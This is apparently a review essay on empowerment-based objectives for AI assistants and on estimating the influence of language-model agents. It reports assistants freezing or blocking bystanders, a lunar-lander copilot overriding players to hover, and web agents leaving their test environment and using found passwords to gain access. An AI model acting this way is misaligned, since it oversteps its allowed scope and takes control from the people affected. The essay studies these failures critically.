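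A helper can estimate these quantities by watching the leader. To estimate empowerment, it would also need to know what would happen if the leader acted differently, which usually requires a simulator. But entropic choice is only the first term of $I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S|A)$, so it counts random outcomes as choices. If the care-home kitchen ignored all orders and sent one of the four dinners at random, each resident would have 2 bits of entropic choice and no empowerment. This doesn't happen when every action has one certain result, as in the grids that Franzmeyer and colleagues used first.

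In one grid, the leader wants an apple on the far side of a door, which stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no reward for the apple. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The helper held the door open with longer horizons and the higher discount factor, but with short horizons and the lower factor it did nothing useful, and the leader never got the apple.

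In another grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end hallway. The leader can get the apple alone unless the helper is in the way. With the higher discount factor, the helper stayed at the entrance to the hallway when its horizon was short, but moved to a distant cell and left the hallway clear when its horizon was long.

A dead-end hallway offers few moves, so a helper with a short horizon loses score whenever the leader goes in. With a horizon of 12 steps, the leader can reach the whole grid even from the end of the hallway. Going in then doesn't lower the helper's score, but blocking the entrance does, because it puts the hallway out of the leader's reach.

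Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a suitable horizon and discount factor prevent the failure. This works in their grid because the leader can walk back out. Suppose instead that the hallway led through a one-way door into a room of three cells. A leader with 30 cells to roam has up to 4.9 bits of choice, but in the room it would have at most 1.6 bits, however far ahead the helper looked. The helper would again have a reason to keep the leader out, as the assistant did with the woman and her plot of land.

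A longer horizon isn't always safer, even in the original grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), a method that Du and colleagues published in 2020. AvE scores a person's situation by how much their final position varies when they move at random. The helper using AvE opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps, and left the hallway clear only with one or two. Of the horizons from 1 to 12 steps, only the two-step horizon worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that AvE's score mixed the helper's own options with the leader's.

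The method did well in larger tasks. In a foraging game, two agents get an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. A helper trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one trained to collect apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three chasers. The chasers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained to maximise its choice than when they shared its reward, perhaps because the choice score gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward mostly changes when the leader is caught.

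In another task, which had no map, the helper divided three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed 34% of the time with a random helper, 8% with a helper trained on their preferences, and 7% to 8% with helpers trained to give them more choice.

These results support the idea that more choice helps with many goals. But in foraging and tag, the researchers calculated immediate choice from the leader's program, so those tasks don't show that a helper could learn it by watching. In tag, the helpers also protected the leader at the chasers' expense by obstructing them, and the helpers' score would have been the same if the chasers had been passers-by.

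### Learning which actions change the future

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to maximise effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. Its contrastive estimate uses two models, both trained to identify the state that followed some steps after a given situation. Both are given the situation and the assistant's action, but only one is also given the person's action. If this extra input makes the correct state easier to identify, the person's action carries information about the future.

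Each model represents situations and future states as lists of numbers, and trains them so that their inner product is large for pairs that belong together. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two models' scores estimates

$$r=\log\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a^H,a^R)}{p(s^+\mid s,a^R)},$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s^+$ the later one, $a^H$ the person's action and $a^R$ the assistant's. Suppose somebody presses a lift button and is upstairs a minute later. If that happens 80% of the time after they press the button, and 40% of the time averaged over everything they might do, the assistant's reward is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. If the button is dead, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The average of this reward is the mutual information, and the assistant learns by trial and error to maximise its discounted total. In a test on a grid, an assistant that considered only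 the immediate reward did much worse.

The first benchmark was a grid in which the simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, the new method and AvE reached similar results, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second benchmark was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports these average rewards for the person, where "reward inference" means trying to work out the person's reward from their behaviour:

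| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The most important comparison is with the random assistant, which did better than AvE in every kitchen and much better than reward inference in Cramped Room. AvE and reward inference were therefore weak competitors. The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, which is good evidence that it helped. But we can learn little from the experiment about the value of inferring goals, since an assistant that inferred them well should also beat a random one.

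In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead makes their choice of pot matter more, but it may not be the quickest way to make soup.

### A guarantee about the person's reward

The same paper proves a link between effective empowerment and what the person achieves. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

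$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $J$ is the person's average reward over possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1.

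The theorem gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. With $\beta=1$, effective empowerment of 0.01 nats guarantees at least 0.27, and 0.04 nats guarantees at least 0.54. An assistant that raised effective empowerment from 0.01 to 0.04 nats could still lower the actual reward from 0.9 to 0.6 without contradicting the theorem. The bound also falls as people get better at choosing. With $\beta=10$, the same two values guarantee only 0.03 and 0.05.

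The theorem assumes that every way of distributing reward over the states of the world is equally likely, which implies that people care as much about the position of a dust particle as about the heating. It also assumes that every state is reachable, and the proof relies on the distant future not depending on where the person is now. These conditions rule out death and buildings that nobody can take down, the cases that caused the most trouble in the thought experiments.

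The proof also implies that an estimate based on a person's ordinary behaviour can count prediction as influence. Over a very long horizon in such a world, the direct effects of any one action fade, but the action can still carry information about the distant future because it reveals the person's goal, which shapes what they do later. For example, if someone hums whenever they are planning to cook, the humming predicts dinner without causing it, as the umbrella predicted rain.

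*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* itself warns that empowerment may conflict with what people want. A family with a new child has fewer holiday options, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. The paper also points out that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective to reduce an opponent's power.

### Adding a bystander

Each of these assistants served one person or team. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander, who has their own goal but isn't included in the assistant's objective. A hospital robot that assists a nurse, for example, also moves among patients and other staff. In their test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander each earn their own reward for reaching a goal, and one person's reward doesn't reduce the other's.

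The first version of the paper compared four objectives on example grids: an estimate of empowerment, AvE, discrete choice and entropic choice. In a grid with a hallway, assistants trained on each of the four blocked the hallway with a box and left the bystander with less influence. The 2026 version tested randomly generated layouts and compared empowerment with an objective based on the user's goal.

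Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with discounting, when the assistant behaves according to $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B(\pi)<J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

A theorem relates this loss to single actions. An action is a local trade-off if it raises the user's expected future empowerment by at least some amount $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with discounting. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

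$$J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi)\ge\eta\,\delta_B-\epsilon.$$

If the trained assistant closes a passage five more times than the random one, and the bystander loses 0.4 bits with each closure and regains at most 1.5 bits from everything else, then the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall.

The theorem is mostly bookkeeping, and it doesn't show that training will produce such actions or that the other gains will be small. It is useful because it attributes the harm to the assistant's actions, since a layout with a passage that could be closed harms nobody unless the assistant closes it. Experiments are needed to find out how often assistants learn to do that.

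### How often bystanders lost control

Each layout was a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander followed the shortest route to their goals, using the standard path-finding algorithm A*, and never changed how they behaved. Some assistants received the user's empowerment as their reward at each step. The others used goal inference, which rewards the assistant for helping the user reach their goal. According to the appendix, these assistants could observe the goal, so they didn't have to infer it.

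Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
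| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The program estimates the empowerment behind these figures over a three-step horizon. It tries each of the person's possible first actions in turn, moves everyone at random for two more steps and records where the person ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first action and the final position, with every first action equally likely. On an open grid without edges and with five possible moves at each step, the score is 0.71 bits, while the three-step capacity is 4.64 bits. The score describes someone who chooses one move and then wanders, so it is only a rough guide to the control of someone following a route.

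Yang and colleagues then looked at what assistants did in the layouts with the most disempowerment. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened with empowerment maximisation but not with goal inference. An assistant that could also pull used boxes from the sides of the grid to make a narrow gap, and stood in it until the user came that way. It did not learn this in every training run.

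In a layout where the assistant could move any box, the bystander began shut in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander lost more when the assistant inferred the user's goal than when it maximised the user's empowerment, because an empowerment-maximising assistant gains something if the user can reach the corner too. This case counts as disempowerment only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, and the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

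Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly as the bystander tried to move near the user. This is the most direct of the four mechanisms because it stops the bystander from moving at all, without changing the surroundings.

### More ability did not always mean more harm

Under empowerment maximisation, giving the assistant the ability to move any box reduced the rate of harm to the bystander from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that with this ability, the assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to hurt the bystander in the process.

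However, an assistant without a body differs in two ways at once: it can reach every box, and it no longer occupies a cell that nobody else can enter. Two of the mechanisms above depend on the assistant blocking a cell, so the loss of that ability may account for part of the fall. The rise from 43% to 56% and the further drop from 31% to 27% are small enough to be due to chance.

Goal inference did no better than empowerment in any row of the table. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are far too large. When the assistant could freeze people, goal inference led it to disempower the bystander in 96 of 100 layouts.

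Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because it treats their movements as interference with the user's progress. They suggest that the empowerment assistant does so less often because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so freezing them raises the estimate less. If this is right, this low rate depends partly on a simplification in the estimate. An assistant that predicted the bystander's real route might find that freezing them keeps the user's way clear, and would then have the same reason to do it as the goal-inference assistant.

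The results therefore give little reason to replace empowerment with the user's goals, at least when other people are present. Neither objective gives the bystander any weight, and an assistant that knows its user's goal can also identify who is in the way of it.

### Counting the bystander's empowerment

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts that varied the positions of a goal and of a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

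Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with this assistant than with one that served only the user, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did much better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is a fault depends on what the user was entitled to. Suppose a robot helps a nurse most by blocking a corridor that patients need. A robot that leaves the corridor open will be less useful to the nurse, and most people would accept that.

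Adding the two quantities with equal weight doesn't protect the bystander from every loss. If closing a passage gives the user 1.5 bits and takes 1.4 from the bystander, the sum goes up, so an assistant maximising it would close the passage. Giving the bystander more weight would prevent this but leave the user worse off in other cases, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer to who should come first. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

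### Fixed people and stronger assistants

These experiments establish that an assistant can take control away from somebody without hostility and with very little skill. Training one of Yang and colleagues' assistants took about three minutes on a single graphics card. The rates are harder to generalise. Their program kept only layouts in which boxes could trap the user at the start, and it placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path. The user therefore began badly off and the bystander well off, which gave the bystander more to lose. The rate for empowerment maximisation was between 27% and 56% in the main experiment and 96% in the layouts with keys, so it clearly depends on the choice of layouts.

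The simulated people also never resisted the assistant. A real bystander who found an assistant standing on their goal would complain, push past it or switch it off. Franzmeyer and colleagues let the leader learn alongside the helper in their grids and got the same results, including the blocked hallway. But the leader could not move the helper or object to it, so it had little to learn. People who can respond might escape some of these harms. They might also give up after a few failures, and an estimate based on their behaviour would then understate the influence they could have.

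Such worlds can't reproduce several of the thought experiments. An assistant that pushes boxes can't persuade the woman to leave her plot empty or make her unsure which building she wants, because the program standing in for her follows the shortest route and has no opinions to change. The only kinds of interference the grids allow are physical obstruction and freezing.

"Capable" here refers only to what the assistant could do, which Yang and colleagues varied, while the argument about over-optimisation concerns how well a system searches for plans. To test that argument, researchers would need to keep the abilities and the layout fixed, strengthen the search, and see whether the person's reward begins to fall while the score still rises. In the foraging game, the leader's choice and its reward improved together during training, so there was no sign of such a turning point. But each agent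 could only step in one of four directions or stay still, which leaves few strange plans for a stronger search to find.

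## Experiments with human participants

In three studies, people used a system that researchers had trained on an information measure or on a substitute that is easier to compute. Participants landed a simulated spacecraft, moved a cursor and wrote short programs. Unlike simulated people, they could change how they behaved and report how much control they felt they had. The studies are small and not fully independent, since Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored all three.

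### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions. The second is its estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that the designer chooses.

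The first test used a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks on a grid. An assistant that maximised empowerment always freed the person, who then took 4.8 steps on average to reach their goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates had the same success rate, and the person took only 2.6 steps on average. But when it had to consider every cell as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. It sometimes put a block on top of the real goal, and the person then stood next to the block and gave no further clues about it.

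Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so Du and colleagues' study with people instead used the variance of the lander's final position over ten sequences of random actions. Variance is not a channel capacity, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out. Two equally likely end points ten metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres, and choosing between them takes 1 bit. Eight equally likely points spread evenly over the same ten metres have a variance of only 10.7 square metres, although choosing among them takes 3 bits.

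Like entropic choice, variance treats random outcomes as if the person had chosen them. A reviewer of *AvE* gave the example of a wheelchair that helps its occupant cross a road. The occupant will almost certainly reach the other side at a pedestrian crossing, while crossing in traffic has many possible outcomes, so the variance measure could favour crossing in traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes noise is low and similar everywhere.

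The study used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Players find it very hard. The copilot could replace the player's commands with its own. It was rewarded for landing between the flags but couldn't see them, so it had to rely on the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands. The empowerment weight was 0.001, which had worked best of the values tried with simulated players (0.00001 to 10).

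Twenty people each played 25 practice games, then 50 games with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it. The order varied, and Du and colleagues didn't tell participants how the copilots differed. Participants landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment-trained copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). Both conditions included a copilot, so this result doesn't show how much either copilot improved on playing alone.

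The evidence that participants felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment term and 3.6 without it, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Their comments suggest that the copilot with the empowerment term steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most could use the extra stability to steer towards the flags.

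### Why the lander hovered

Du and colleagues found that if the empowerment weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. They don't report how often this happened or at what weight it began.

A lander can reach many positions while it is in the air, but it stays where it is once it has landed. Suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, while each step in the air earns a bonus of 10 points before weighting. Ignoring discounting, hovering for 1,000 steps earns 10 points at a weight of 0.001 and 1,000 points at a weight of 0.1. The copilot should land in the first case and hover in the second. The game also penalises players who run out of time, but with a large enough weight, the bonus would exceed any fixed penalty.

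In an online discussion of Jacob Cannell's essay, a commenter took the hovering as evidence that human empowerment is not a safe thing to maximise, because the player wants to land and landing uses up options. Cannell replied that the copilot worked as intended with the right weight, so the failure was only a badly chosen setting. He also thought the game was too short for us to learn much about reality from it. He argued that if fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the pilot could live for years after landing, then landing safely would be the best plan for empowerment too.

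Cannell is right that a small weight on empowerment helped people, and that a longer horizon can make landing worthwhile. But Du and colleagues could recognise a bad weight because they knew the player wanted to land. They had also put landing into the copilot's reward, which kept a small empowerment term from dominating the copilot's behaviour. A designer who didn't know the person's goal could not have done either.

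A longer horizon would also solve only part of the problem. Limited fuel gives the copilot a deadline, but no reason to land sooner unless the remaining fuel would be useful later. If the pilot can choose between eight landing sites and can't take off again, the copilot still gains by keeping her in the air until the last safe moment, just as the assistant gained when the woman left her plot empty. So the hovering is a real, if thinly documented, example of an empowerment term working against the person's goal. It doesn't show that every weight or horizon would lead to the same result.

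### An interface that learns without labels

The interface that Reddy and colleagues designed has a narrower job than the copilot. It translates a person's signals into actions, and nobody tells it what the signals mean or what the person is trying to do. Its score for each possible translation is the two-part objective from the discussion of the shuffled keyboard, $I(S_t;X_t)+I(X_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$, which simplifies to

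$$H(X_t)-H(X_t\mid S_t,S_{t+1}),$$

where $X_t$ is the person's command and $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are the states before and after it.

The first term, $H(X_t)$, rewards varied commands. Without it, an interface could score well by frustrating someone until they always sent the same command, which would be perfectly predictable. The second term penalises commands that an observer couldn't work out from the states before and after. As John Wentworth's coin example shows, a high score doesn't require the commands to affect anything the person cares about.

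The interface begins with random settings. The person tries to do their task for ten rounds, while the computer records each command and the states before and after it. The computer then estimates the mutual information with the lower bound

$$I\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[T(x,s,s')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(\bar x,s,s')-a(s,s')}+a(s,s')-1\big].$$

$T$ is a neural network's score for how well a command $x$ fits a change from $s$ to $s'$. $\bar x$ is a command drawn at random from the records, and $a$ is a second network that adjusts the baseline for each change. The estimate is high if the networks can distinguish the real command from a random one. The computer trains them on some of the records and calculates the estimate on the rest, so that memorised examples don't inflate it.

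A statistical model then predicts how other settings would score and picks the next ones to try. Over many repetitions, the interface adapts to the person while the person learns to use it. To avoid keeping people waiting, Reddy and colleagues trained the networks for only 1,000 short steps each time. They argue this is enough because only the ranking of the interfaces matters, but lower bounds can rank interfaces in the wrong order.

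They tested this hypothesis on 540,000 recorded steps from earlier studies, in which people had typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. In four of the five tasks, people tended to do better with interfaces that had higher scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

One set of Lunar Lander records at first showed a strong negative correlation. The assistant in that study had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it later in the game. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues replaced $S_{t+1}$ with the state at the end of the game, but they made this change after seeing how well people had done. They acknowledge that choosing the time gap requires knowing how soon the person wants their commands to take effect, and call this the main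 limit on how generally the method can be used.

### A rotated mouse and a hand-controlled lander

Twelve people then used the method to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. The interface could change only the angle by which it rotated the direction of their mouse. Each participant tried five random angles and up to 30 angles chosen by the method, for ten rounds each. Within half an hour of training, the method found angles that brought people closer to the target than random ones did. Across people and angles, the rank correlation between the mutual information score and performance was 0.87.

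The method tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moved the cursor in the opposite direction to the mouse. This is like the reversed heating switch, except that people could see what was happening. One participant described "just doing the opposite of what I normally did", and found 90 degrees the hardest. The score didn't reliably distinguish a normal mouse from a reversed one, but people could cope with either when they had only one angle to learn.

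The comparison with random angles is a low standard, because an ordinary mouse was one of the two solutions. Participants also had up to 300 rounds with the adaptive interface and only 50 with the random ones, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They rated their agreement that the system had improved over time at 5.8 out of 7 for the adaptive interface and 3.3 for the random ones. Their rating of how much control they felt rose from 4.1 to 4.9, which was not statistically significant.

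In a harder test, the paper's first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. A webcam measured the distances from his thumb to his four fingertips, and an interface with eight adjustable parameters converted these into thruster commands. After 200 games he usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed. The final interface couldn't fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine, but he could still descend by alternating between that combination and the right thruster. This shows that the method can find a usable mapping where no natural one exists, but the result may not hold for people who didn't design the method.

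### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use large language models (LLMs) to suggest code as they type. A long suggestion may start well and then include a choice that the programmer would have made differently. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make. Someone typing routine code has little effective empowerment, because an observer could predict what they will type.

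Their method, called Empower, prepares the training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Give a language model the text before the cut, and calculate how probable it considers each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next.
3. Multiply these probabilities, and keep the longest stretch of text for which the product stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold chosen by the researchers.
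4. Train the assistant to continue the program with this stretch of text.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 40%. Their product is 90% after three tokens and 36% after four. With a threshold of 0.32, the product has to stay above 80%, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method needs no user ratings, because Ellis and colleagues assume that people would accept text they wrote themselves. In their experiments, however, another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the training programs. It made one attempt at each of 4,138 programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept its attempts whether or not they worked.

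By the bound given earlier, effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of what the person does. Here that entropy is $H(A|s)$, where $A$ is what the programmer writes next and $s$ is the program so far. Ellis and colleagues estimate it as $-\log_2 p(a|s)$, where $a$ is the one piece of text that the program actually contains next and $p(a|s)$ is the language model's probability for it.

Estimating entropy from a single program can be misleading. If programmers choose one option 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the program contains the common option and 3.3 bits if it contains the rare one. The assistant may therefore learn to keep writing past a point where programmers face a real decision, because this programmer happened to make the usual choice.

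High entropy also doesn't mean a choice matters. The later program normally still contains what the programmer typed, so effective empowerment is close to the entropy. An unpredictable variable name therefore counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm. This is the same problem as with the scribe's notes, though here it only affects where a suggestion ends.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

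Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a language model playing the programmer. The model could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower and, in brackets, with the best alternative in the paper's tables. The alternatives were the same assistant without training, with or without a limit on length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

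| Assistant model | Gemma-3-27B as programmer | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% (10.1%) | 21.8% (19.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% (7.0%) | 28.2% (17.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% (10.1%) | 24.9% (17.4%) |

Empowerment did best in all six comparisons, although the difference between 21.8% and 19.8% could be due to chance. The tables give no results for programmers working alone, so part of the advantage may come from doing less damage than the other assistants.

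The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on continuations chosen without the threshold. This doesn't follow from the paper's tables, where the improvement is 191% in one such comparison and ranges from 31% to 184% in the others. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, either simulating a player on a grid with lava or simulating an unusual keyboard. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was a language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

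Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven of the 18 found the Empower assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, 9.6 compared with 12.9.

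The Empower assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant. People seem to have liked being interrupted less, but we can't tell this effect apart from the effect of where the suggestions stopped. An assistant whose suggestions were just as few and short, but stopped at random points, would have been a better comparison.

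Ellis and colleagues also used a much looser threshold than in the simulations, 4 instead of 0.32, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. With a threshold of 4, the training text could include continuations to which the language model assigned a probability of only slightly more than 6%, such as one of 15 equally likely options. The assistant that people preferred had therefore not learned to stop at every decision.

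The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not control. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them, which suggests that preference is a poor substitute for control. The coding study is therefore good evidence that programmers liked the assistant, but weaker evidence that it gave them more influence over their programs.

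### How much each system could change

| System | What it could change | Worst behaviour reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lander copilot | Any of the player's commands | Hovered instead of landing |
| Learned interface | One angle, or eight numbers for hand gestures | Reversed the mouse |
| Coding assistant | Suggestions that the programmer could ignore | Made unwanted suggestions |

Of the three systems, the copilot had the most freedom and behaved worst. The systems differ in too many other ways to establish that freedom was the reason, but the result fits the theory, since the copilot could override the player, while the coding assistant couldn't prevent anyone from finishing a program.

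The systems also differed in how extensively they searched for a high score. The cursor study tried at most 30 adaptive angles with each of 12 people, or 360 in total. In the earlier example, one plan in 100,000 scored highly and gave the person no control. If such interfaces were equally rare, the study would have had less than a 0.4% chance of finding one. The coding assistant didn't search for a high score. It imitated text that researchers had selected in advance, so it wasn't rewarded for making the programmer hesitate or become less predictable.

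Success under these conditions shows that information measures can help designers choose between a limited set of reasonable actions. It is very weak evidence about a system that can rearrange someone's surroundings or influence what they want, because none of the three systems tested could do either. Only one study reports what happened when empowerment dominated the reward, and in that study the assistant got in the player's way.

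Even a narrow system can change people indirectly. Another reviewer of *AvE* warned that an aggressive copilot might alter how people play, and wondered how crashes it caused affected their later games. The lander study measured landings and opinions, so its results don't show whether the copilot had these effects. None of the studies included a bystander.

Ellis and colleagues suggest giving such assistants more freedom, such as letting them recognise when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. Suppose a manager approves 98% of the payments that reach her desk. Her decision has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so by this measure she loses little if the assistant approves payments automatically. But she reviews payments to catch the 2% she wouldn't approve. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas the manager might not find out about a bad payment until the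 money was gone.

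## Measuring and limiting the influence of AI agents

AI agents also have empowerment, which developers might want to measure. Researchers have begun to estimate it for language-model agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by typing commands, for example to a web browser. Developers could use such estimates to learn how much an agent can affect without testing each ability separately. Other researchers have proposed penalising agents during training for their influence.

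### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's effective empowerment from records of its behaviour. In a small world, one can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action led to each state. Counting works badly with text, because two descriptions of the same situation may share hardly any words.

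EELMA therefore starts with a text-embedding model, which turns each observation and command into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then applies the contrastive comparison that other researchers used to train assistants, which tests whether knowing the agent's command makes the later state easier to pick out.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a grid with movable boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. When another language model had reworded the observations, EELMA's root-mean-square error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. In an appendix, however, EELMA's average estimate for the puzzle from reworded observations was only 0.025 bits, while counting on the original descriptions gave 0.295. EELMA can apparently miss most of an agent's influence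 when small differences in wording matter.

The estimates changed in a plausible way when the agents were altered. When the agents were not told to reason step by step, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and they also earned less reward.

### How closely the estimates follow success

The more realistic test was WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents perform tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on four sites. On three of them, agents with higher estimates tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not getting to the right page.

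The reward in this comparison is discounted, so an agent earns less for a task that takes it longer. Plain success gives a different picture. Adding up the results for the three models whose figures appear in the appendix gives:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate over the four sites |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99 of 655 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 92 of 655 | 0.59 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 of 655 | 0.42 bits |

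o3 solved the most tasks but had the same average estimate as the model that solved the fewest. It usually needed more steps, which lowered its discounted reward. Using the estimates to judge what these agents could eventually get done would have underrated o3.

The correlation is also much weaker when all the sites are taken together. It was 0.39 over the 16 combinations of model and site, which could be due to chance. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse, with the best reaching only 0.16.

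Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the imitation of Reddit but had a fairly high estimate. In 43 of its 106 attempts, it had left the test environment, mostly for the real Reddit. This makes the estimate a poor guide to task success, but someone worried about containment would want it to be high when an agent leaves its test environment.

The other, less useful failure occurred in a simulated retail help desk, where the models solved only 3% to 7% of tasks and smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages. Like the scribe's notes, these messages record the agent's faulty commands but give it no control over anything a customer cares about.

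### Moments when an agent gains influence

Song and colleagues also looked for single actions that give an agent more influence. They removed the automatic login from one of the sites, so that the agent had to find a username and password and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini never did. (The standard instructions in the appendix include the address of a page of passwords, so finding them may have taken little ingenuity.)

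The estimated mutual information averaged 0.15 bits for typing a valid password and −0.11 bits for typing an invalid one, a statistically significant difference. The difference for usernames was not significant, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access. True mutual information can't be negative, so the average for invalid passwords must be at least 0.11 bits too low. This makes the comparison between valid and invalid entries more informative than either number alone.

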